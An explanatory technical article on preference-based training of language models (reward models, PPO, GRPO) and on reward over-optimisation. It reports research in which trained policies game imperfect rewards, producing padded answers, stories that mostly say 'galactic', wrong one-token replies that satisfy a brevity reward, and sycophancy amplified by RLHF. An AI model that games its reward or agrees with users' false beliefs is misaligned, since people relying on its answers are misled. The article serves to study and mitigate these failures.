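# Reward over-optimisation, reward uncertainty and group-wise comparison in preference-based training of language models

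## How language models are trained on preferences

Preference-based training adjusts a language model towards the kind of answer that people pick when they compare several. It comes late in the model's development. By then the model has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, and developers have usually fine-tuned it on example answers written by people. The best-known form of preference-based training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Sometimes another language model, rather than people, compares the answers, but the method stays much the same.

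Developers ask people to compare answers because comparing two is often much easier than writing an ideal one for the model to copy, and because questions of tone, creativity or harmlessness seldom have a single correct response (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In mathematics and programming, developers now mostly base rewards on whether a program can confirm the answer. Preferences still matter where no program can do this, and Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, give clinical counselling and creative writing as examples.

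The policy is the language model being trained. For a prompt $x$, it assigns each possible response $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the same model before this stage of training.

### Collecting comparisons

The standard method is to collect comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and train the policy against that reward model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used it at OpenAI to produce summaries of Reddit posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to general instructions and produced InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no such training.

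For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. The reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairs, so labellers can produce many comparisons with little effort, though the pairs overlap heavily. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping the pairs from each prompt together in one training example prevented this.

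Each item of preference data consists of a prompt, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, two models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the human rater preferred that answer. Many cases are less clear-cut. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

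### Fitting the reward model

A reward model gives a response a numerical score, $r(x, y)$. Developers usually build one by replacing a language model's final layer, which predicts tokens, with a layer that outputs one number. The labellers only said which response was better, so developers have no correct scores to train the reward model on.

The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons, fills that gap. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

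$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to what the labeller actually chose, averaged over the data:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

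A pair of responses adds 0.13 to the loss if the reward model scores the preferred response two points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores it two points below. Training adjusts the scores so that the gaps between them fit the choices as closely as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this "logistic regression on reward differences".

### Scores from different prompts

Only differences enter that loss, and this has a consequence that is easy to miss. Take any reward $r$ and add a number $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone. Then

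$$\big[r(x,y_w) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_l) + c(x)\big] = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

and every predicted preference, and so the loss, stays exactly as it was. Comparisons fix a reward only up to a constant for each prompt. One reward model might score all answers to a tax question around 1 and all poems about the sea around 6, another might do the reverse, and no comparison in the data could tell them apart. A score of 6 for a poem and 1 for a tax answer is no evidence that the poem is better.

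Developers do shift the scores. Ouyang and colleagues, for instance, shifted theirs so that the human-written demonstrations had an average score of zero. This sets one constant for the whole dataset but does not set the separate constant for each prompt.

In practice the constants carry some information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, pooled responses to many prompts and kept the 30% that a reward model scored highest. People had rated the responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The sets chosen by six reward models had average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, against 2.83 for a random pick. The researchers then removed the constants by subtracting, for each prompt, the average score of a separate batch of responses to it. This didn't change the order within each prompt, but the average rating of the selected set fell for all six models. For the three trained on pairwise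 preferences, it fell by between 0.15 and 0.33 points. These three models had therefore learned something about which prompts attract good answers, even though nothing in the loss requires it. The signal is partial. In a separate experiment, a model trained to match each prompt's average rating selected responses rated 0.18 points higher than those a Bradley-Terry model selected. Scores from different prompts need not be comparable, so anyone who compares them should test whether they are.

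### The training objective

With a reward model in hand, the obvious plan is to train the policy for the highest expected score. But the reward model has seen a limited range of responses, and its scores become less trustworthy as the policy drifts away from them. Developers therefore charge the policy for drifting. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

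The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single style of answer and to keep its responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

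This problem has an exact solution. For a single prompt, some rearranging turns the objective into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, where

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

and $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The policy appears only in the second term, which is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$.

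Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and the reward model scores one of them one point higher. The optimal policy favours that response by about 2.7 to 1 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 to 1 when $\beta = 0.1$. With a small $\beta$, a modest difference in score therefore makes the policy almost always choose the higher-scoring response, whether or not it is better.

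Adding a constant $c(x)$ to every reward for a prompt also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because it multiplies every weight for that prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are divided by $Z(x)$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state as lemmas that rewards differing only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. Their method, DPO, rearranges the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, so developers can fit the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

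### Best-of-n, PPO and GRPO

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ by summing over every possible response, so in practice people approximate.

Best-of-n sampling is the crudest approach and changes no weights. The policy produces $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compute the distance of best-of-n from the reference policy as $\log n - (n-1)/n$. This is about 1.8 for $n = 16$ and 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$, so moving further away takes many more samples. Best-of-n is convenient for experiments because researchers can vary the strength of the optimisation without training anything. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested it alongside a direct approximation of $\pi^*$, made by drawing 8,192 responses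 per prompt from the reference policy and reweighting them by exponentiated reward. With both procedures, the peak gain in quality grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, generates responses with the current policy and raises or lowers the probability of each token according to its advantage. The advantage measures how much better or worse the outcome was than a second network, the value model, predicted. PPO also clips the ratio between each token's new and old probabilities, which removes the incentive to move the policy far in a single update.

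The value model adds to the memory and computation needed for training because it is typically about as large as the policy. It also has to learn a prediction for every token, although the reward model usually gives only a single score at the end. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that does not use a value model.

1. Sample a group: the current policy generates $G$ responses to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64.
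2. Score each response. The reward model takes the prompt and one response at a time, and returns $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
3. Subtract the group's mean score, $\bar r$, from each score.
4. Divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores, $s$. The result is the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

5. Update the policy. Every token of response $i$ gets the advantage $A_i$; the update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, with PPO's clipping and a KL penalty towards the reference policy.

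If four responses score 1, 3, 3 and 5, the mean is 3, the standard deviation is 1.41, and the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Adding ten to every score leaves the advantages unchanged, so the arbitrary constant for each prompt is harmless here as well. But scores of 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1 also produce the same advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the differences, so a group of near-ties can change the policy as much as a group with a clear winner. Baldo and colleagues omit this division from their version. If all the scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt, a weakness that *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) attributes to the lack of a value model.

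*DeepSeekMath* used this method to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. Variants are now common. According to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), a theoretical study of training on verifiable rewards, many implementations drop the KL penalty by setting $\beta$ to zero.

### GRPO still scores responses one at a time

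In step 2, the reward model scores each response without using the others as input, which is pointwise scoring. The group is used only afterwards, when the advantages are calculated from those scores. The name "group relative" can therefore be misunderstood. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* introduces GRPO as using relative performance "instead of evaluating each generated response in isolation", which is a fair description of the advantage but misleading about the reward.

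Group-wise comparison here means changing step 2 so that the reward comes from how a response ranks against the rest of its group. A judge (a language model prompted to assess responses) might read several responses together, or a program might turn scores into ranks or win rates. Steps 3 to 5 can then use those rewards like any others, so a developer can use GRPO with or without group-wise comparison.

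Subtracting the group's mean reward in GRPO removes errors that the whole group shares but leaves errors that differ between responses, and those affect what the policy learns. For example, suppose a reward model wrongly adds a point to any answer over 500 words. If every answer in a group is that long, subtracting the mean removes the error. If only half are, the long answers keep an undeserved advantage, and the update makes long answers more likely.

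### Over-optimisation

The score that training maximises is a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for quality. Researchers check it against a gold reward, a more trusted measure that they never train against, such as fresh human ratings or a much larger reward model. Over-optimisation means that further training raises the proxy reward while the gold reward stalls or falls. It is often caused by reward hacking, in which the policy gains reward by exploiting a flaw in the score.

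Reward over-optimisation often makes answers longer without making them better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists the exploitation of writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking. Stiennon and colleagues found early evidence of this bias. They had people make small edits that improved summaries, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. When the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model scored it higher 62.6% of the time, while human judges chose it 76.4% of the time. Singhal (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained policies on a reward that measured only length. This reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF had brought over models fine-tuned on demonstrations alone, which suggests that the evaluations, as well as the reward models, favoured longer answers.

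Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) show in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* that much of the added length is unnecessary. They trained Qwen3-8B, a more recent open model from Alibaba, using ordinary GRPO and a reward model. They then repeated the training with each reward scaled down according to the response's length relative to its group's average. The second version gained as much reward with far fewer tokens per answer and performed about as well after training.

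Quality can also fall. When Baldo and colleagues trained a language model with a reward model for short stories, the reward kept rising through 200 steps, but the score on a separate creative-writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By then almost every story, whatever the prompt, contained the word "galactic".

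## How errors in the reward turn into over-optimisation

No reward learned from preferences matches true quality exactly. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, write the proxy reward as

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + e(x,y)$$

Here $q$ is the true quality of the response, which a gold reward is meant to measure, and $e$ is the error. Training uses only their sum. A response may score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so any procedure that favours high scores favours both good responses and overrated ones.

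### Selecting for quality and error together

Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a prompt, and the proxy reward for each is its quality plus the reward model's error. Quality and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so the proxy rewards have variance 2. The largest of eight draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring response has an expected proxy reward of $1.42 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 2.0$. On average, half of that is error, so the selected response has an expected quality of about 1.0, compared with 1.42 if the reward model were perfect.

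The errors average zero over many responses. They don't average zero over the winners, because picking the highest score partly means picking the luckiest error. Gao and colleagues give the general rule, which for normal quality and error with mean zero is

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid r] = r \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\text{Var}(q) + \text{Var}(e)}$$

If the error variance were 4 instead of 1, the highest-scoring of the eight would have an expected score of 3.2 but an expected quality of only 0.6.

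Training with a KL penalty gives the same split, because the optimal policy weights each response by $e^{r/\beta} = e^{q/\beta} \cdot e^{e/\beta}$, which reweights quality and error separately. For normal distributions, this raises average quality by $\text{Var}(q)/\beta$ and average error by $\text{Var}(e)/\beta$. If both variances are 1, a $\beta$ of 1 raises the average proxy reward by 2 and average quality by 1, while a $\beta$ of 0.5 raises them by 4 and 2.

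So the proxy reward increasingly overstates the gain, but harder training still raises the gold reward. This gap between proxy and gold reward isn't over-optimisation by itself. Gao and colleagues call it regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They point out that if nothing else were wrong, the gold reward would always rise with the proxy, but in their experiments it eventually fell.

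### Why quality falls

Drop the assumption that error is independent of quality. As $\beta$ shrinks and optimisation gets stronger, the average quality of the optimal policy changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[q]}{d(1/\beta)} = \text{Cov}(q, r) = \text{Var}(q) + \text{Cov}(q, e)$$

where the variance and covariances are those among the responses the policy currently gives. Independent error has zero covariance with quality, and the reweighting keeps it that way, so quality can't fall. It falls only when $\text{Cov}(q,e)$ is more negative than $-\text{Var}(q)$. In words, the reward model must overrate bad responses by enough to outweigh everything it gets right.

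A few bad but overrated responses are enough to cause over-optimisation. Suppose 1 response in 1,000 has a true quality of −2 and an error of +10, giving it a proxy reward of 8, and all the others have zero quality and zero error. At $\beta = 2$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the flawed response by $e^4 \approx 55$ and gives it a probability of about 5%. At $\beta = 1$, the factor is $e^8 \approx 2{,}981$ and the probability is about 75%. As $\beta$ falls from 2 to 1, the average proxy reward rises from 0.4 to 6.0, while average quality falls from −0.1 to −1.5. Best-of-n favours the flawed response more gradually, returning it for 1.6% of prompts at n = 16 and 63% at n = 1,000.

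In practice the other responses differ in quality too. If the remaining 999 in 1,000 vary as in the earlier example, with independent normal quality and error of variance 1, the result looks like this:

| $\beta$ | Share of flawed responses | Average proxy reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7% | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 4% | 1.29 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 52% | 5.14 | −0.57 |
| 0.5 | 99% | 7.98 | −1.98 |

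Quality first improves, because the policy is mostly choosing among ordinary responses, and then collapses as the policy increasingly chooses the flawed response. At $\beta = 4$, a developer who read 100 samples would have a 50% chance of not seeing the flawed response. The word "galactic" may have spread through Baldo and colleagues' short stories in this way.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a related formula for the whole move from the reference policy to the optimal one. The average of any bounded trait $g$ changes by

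$$\frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

They apply it to sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. Because the exponential weights very high rewards so heavily, a few sycophantic answers that receive them can increase sycophancy even if the reward model scores corrections higher on average. The formula also implies that if the reference policy almost never agrees with a false claim, sycophancy will barely increase unless the reward for agreeing is enormous.

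Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in response quality to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes the policy outside the range where the reward model tracks quality. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy will then produce answers far longer than any the labellers saw. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this kind of failure especially hard to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

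Errors in the reward can cause over-optimisation even if they average zero at every level of quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe a case where quality is normally distributed with variance 1. The reward model makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on responses within one unit of the average quality, and no errors on the rest. The highest scores go mostly to middling responses with large positive errors. Keeping only responses that score above 1.5 gives an average quality of about 0.7, and raising the threshold to 3 reduces it to about 0.3.

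### Heavy-tailed error

The formula for the optimal policy also needs $Z(x)$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference policy, to be finite. It is infinite when the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

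The construction raises the probability of rewards above a high threshold $t$ to $c/t$, which adds at least roughly $c$ to the average reward. The KL divergence is about $c/t$ times the logarithm of the factor by which that probability increased. Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$. Raising the probability of errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds at least 10 to the average reward, for a KL divergence of about 0.15. Raising the probability of errors above 100,000 to 0.01% still adds at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.002. For comparison, best-of-16 sampling has a divergence of 1.8. If the error is normally distributed, the logarithm grows with $t^2$, so raising the threshold increases the divergence instead of reducing it.

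If quality is light-tailed, a policy that stays close to its starting point gives answers of nearly the same average quality as before. Its reward can still be enormous, and the KL penalty does not prevent this outcome, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

The theorem shows only that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that training on the usual objective would more likely drive both reward and KL divergence up. They also prove that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then average quality grows without bound as $\beta$ approaches zero. But if the error is independent of quality and has a much heavier tail, then selecting by a threshold, as in the previous example, brings average quality back to that of the reference policy once the threshold is high enough.

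Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models have heavy tails. They gave both models 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and gave the larger, Starling 7B-alpha, another 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Starling's rewards looked roughly normal on the chat model's text but were ambiguous on random tokens. The researchers also searched for sequences with extreme rewards. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 and add less than 0.03 to the average reward. These results suggest that the tails are not heavy, though two small models are too few to be conclusive. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments probably came from dependence between error and quality.

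### When a reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected proxy reward of a policy and $J^*(\pi)$ its expected true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J(\pi) < J(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J^*(\pi) > J^*(\pi')$$

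A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. For example, suppose the owner of a cleaning robot values three rooms equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if each policy cleans a fixed set of rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

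If the set includes every stochastic policy, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Language models are stochastic policies, so practically every learned reward is hackable in this sense. The definition covers possible failures, whether or not training would ever lead to them.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical test. The proxy must correlate with the true reward across the responses of a reference policy, and hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under that policy. The proxy in the table above meets both conditions. Its correlation with quality under the reference policy is about 0.68, which most developers would consider respectable, but training on the proxy at $\beta = 1$ produces a worse policy than no training.

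Reward hacking can occur even when the rewards are accurate. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained models on the sum of two accurate rewards, one for a correct mathematical answer and one for an answer under 200 tokens. Brevity is much easier to achieve than correctness, and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, asked for a remainder, learned to reply with only "1", which was wrong. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the summed reward solved 22% of problems within four attempts, compared with 58% when brevity was rewarded only for correct answers.

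### Five kinds of error

Whether a reward error matters depends on how it varies between responses to the same prompt. Its source determines whether a developer can reduce it.

| Error | Example | Does more preference data reduce it? | Does repeated scoring reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant for each prompt | Every answer to a tax question scores 5 points too high | No | No |
| Distorted scale | All gaps between scores are twice as large as they should be | Often | No |
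| Random judge noise | A judge scores the same answer 6 on one run and 8 on the next | No | Yes |
| Ignorance about unfamiliar responses | A reward model has never met a poem in dialect | Yes, if the data cover such responses | No |
| Shared bias | Long answers gain an undeserved point | Not if the new data have the same slant | No |

A constant for each prompt, as explained earlier, causes trouble only when someone compares scores from different prompts.

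A distorted scale is easy to overlook because it needn't change any ranking. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that multiplying every reward by $c$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $c$. In the example with one flawed response, doubling all scores at $\beta = 2$ would raise that response's probability from 5% to 75%, although the higher-scoring response in every pair would stay the same. More comparisons help to estimate the scale if the Bradley-Terry model holds, because the gap between two rewards then determines how often labellers disagree. If labellers never disagree about a pair, though, the training loss keeps falling as the gap widens. GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes a uniform stretch but not an uneven one, such as a scale that squeezes the scores of all the good answers together. Replacing scores with ranks removes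 both kinds of distortion.

Random judge noise is the kind of error that averaging reduces. In the best-of-eight example, averaging four independent scores per response would cut the error variance from 1 to 0.25 and raise the expected quality of the winner from 1.0 to 1.27. An ordinary reward model gives a response the same score every time, so averaging repeated scores from it doesn't help. Its nearest equivalent to judge noise is inconsistency in its training labels, and more data reduces the error this causes.

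The rare, extreme errors that make quality collapse most likely come from the reward model lacking relevant training data. New comparisons help most when labellers judge the kinds of response that the policy has begun to produce. Where such data are missing, separately trained reward models may disagree, and uncertainty penalties rely on that disagreement.

Shared bias is harder to detect, because repeated scores or several reward models can all be wrong in the same way. If raters like being agreed with, as Shapira and colleagues show, a reward model that fits their choices will reward agreement. More data from the same raters only makes the model fit their bias more precisely, but different data can help.

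### Shortcuts that reward models learn

A shortcut is a feature that goes along with good answers in the training data without making them good. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) defines the resulting failure as a large drop in how often the reward model picks the preferred response on data where the feature and the preference no longer go together.

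*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) isolated such features by having a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Across the features, the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time, and for jargon and vagueness the four reward models tested disagreed with it more than half the time. A strong preference isn't always an error, however. Models favoured list formatting in 89.5% of pairs, but people often liked it too, and the reward models disagreed with them only about 15% of the time.

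These reward models had all been trained on the same public preference dataset, so the researchers could search it for the cause. When only one of two responses used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was only 54.4%. A slight imbalance in the labels can therefore accompany a much stronger preference in the reward model. Further training on pairs that marked the exaggerated response as worse reduced the average conflict with human judgement to 32.5%, but most of the problem remained.

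Some newer reward models reverse biases found in older ones, such as the preference for long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the top-ranked model on a major benchmark. For school mathematics problems, they paired an incorrect answer first with a correct one of similar length, then with a padded version of the correct answer, which averaged 477 words. An older model did no better than chance on the first comparison but readily chose the padded correct answer. Several newer models, trained on data curated to remove the bias towards length, were worse at recognising the correct answer when it was padded.

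Other biases were more uniform. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The researchers also took questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own and had the user suggest a wrong answer. The reward models then preferred agreement with the user between 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the model. Removing a single direction from a model's internal activations reduced the biases about length and hedging, but couldn't reduce harmful agreement without also reducing helpful agreement or causing other losses.

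Style can outweigh quality in a reward model's score. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses real user votes to test five reward models on pairs where style and the user's preference favour different responses. The models picked the preferred response between 20% and 51% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. The pairs were chosen to be hard, so these figures don't describe everyday accuracy. Editing only the final layer, which outputs the score, raised accuracy by 18 points on average and took the weakest model from 20% to 56%. The models evidently already contained much of the information needed to judge these pairs, but the final layer weighted it badly.

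Developers can target more specific shortcuts than length. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identifies six, including redundant elaboration and prestigious language, and trains three reward models on examples built to counter them, which improves the models' results on tests of bias. But shortcuts are linked, so penalising one can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for each token. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Runs without the penalty showed neither the rise in confidence nor the fall in accuracy. A likely reason is that hedging takes words, so a penalty on length discourages it.

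By contrast, the length correction that Li, Lou and colleagues used left performance about the same, though with a different model and different tests. A better score on a fixed set of responses isn't enough to show that a correction has worked. Lamparth and colleagues prove that removing a bias, moving it to another feature and overcorrecting it can all produce identical results on such a set, even if the true quality of every response in it is known. To tell these outcomes apart, a developer has to examine what the policy writes after training.

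## Measuring over-optimisation and testing a remedy

To detect over-optimisation, researchers need to measure the gold reward at many points in a run, precisely enough to catch small changes. This is expensive with human raters, so Gao and colleagues (2022) replaced the raters with a reward model. Their GPT-3-era models are out of date, but researchers still use the design.

### A reward model in place of people

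The gold reward was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. A policy generated pairs of responses, and the researchers marked the one the gold model scored higher as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons this way, kept 10% for validation and used the rest to train proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

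The gold model is deliberately larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which used the same design to test ensembles, explains that the difference in size imitates the way real human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

Gao and colleagues plotted both scores against $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. Two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

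$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The starting policy scores zero. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The second formula can't hold very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

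The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero. That is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gold reward there is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With the illustrative values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$:

| Samples, $n$ | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

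Most of the gain comes early, and the curve is nearly flat around the peak, so a developer could pass it without noticing. Halving $\beta$ would double the height of the peak and move it to a KL divergence of 16. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, before they ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$. The formula still predicted the gold reward well in the larger experiment, which is better evidence for it than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

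The curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers according to a small proxy was "A sponge". The best of 100 was about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model is also a reward model with errors, and the design can't detect errors that both models make.

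### The effects of size and data

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so quality peaked later and higher. The coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size, so the researchers could predict the peak from that size.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons substantially improved the gold reward.

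PPO moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Their curves look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward, though PPO reaches a higher peak. A KL penalty kept the policy from moving as far, much as ending the run early would have, but it did not improve the gold reward at any given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

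They had less success finding a formula for the effect of data. In 2026, Aouad and colleagues found one using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. The peak gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, $M$. Their theory treats optimisation as picking the best of many responses whose scores are normally distributed. The expected best of $m$ draws grows as $\sqrt{2\log m}$, and $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses. If the peak were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%.

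According to the same theory, the KL divergence a developer can allow grows with $\log M$, so a limit that suits a large dataset is too loose for a small one. The pattern held when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, though, plain $\log M$ fitted about as well as its square root. The experiments only selected or reweighted samples from the reference policy, so the formula remains untested for policies changed by training.

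Gao and colleagues also predicted that retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons during a run would reduce over-optimisation. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that it does, but that improvements begin to level off after three rounds.

### Does benchmark accuracy predict over-optimisation?

Developers usually look at a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark, meaning how often it gives the preferred response the higher score. Few draw a full curve for every reward model they consider.

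Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, and used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine. They measured how much of the gain from training on the gold reward remained when the policy was trained on a proxy instead. The proxy's accuracy correlated with this share at 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO, but reward models with similar accuracy led to quite different degrees of over-optimisation. Randomly flipped labels are also a less harmful source of error than a consistent bias towards long answers, so these correlations may overstate how well accuracy predicts the share of the gain that remains.

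Best-of-n sampling and PPO differ more with ordinary reward models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark on which a reward model usually has to pick the one correct response out of four. Across 113 reward models, scores correlated at 0.87 with the results of best-of-16 sampling. The researchers then used 17 reward models for PPO. Reward models scoring from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good policies, while some of the top-scoring ones produced worse policies because they were built on a different base model from the policy's.

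Part of the explanation is that accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) squeezed a gold model's scores together without changing their order. This produced a perfectly accurate reward model that improved the policy more slowly than inaccurate ones did. With longer training, however, the gold reward under the inaccurate models levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, so the finding is about the speed of training and doesn't make inaccurate reward models safer.

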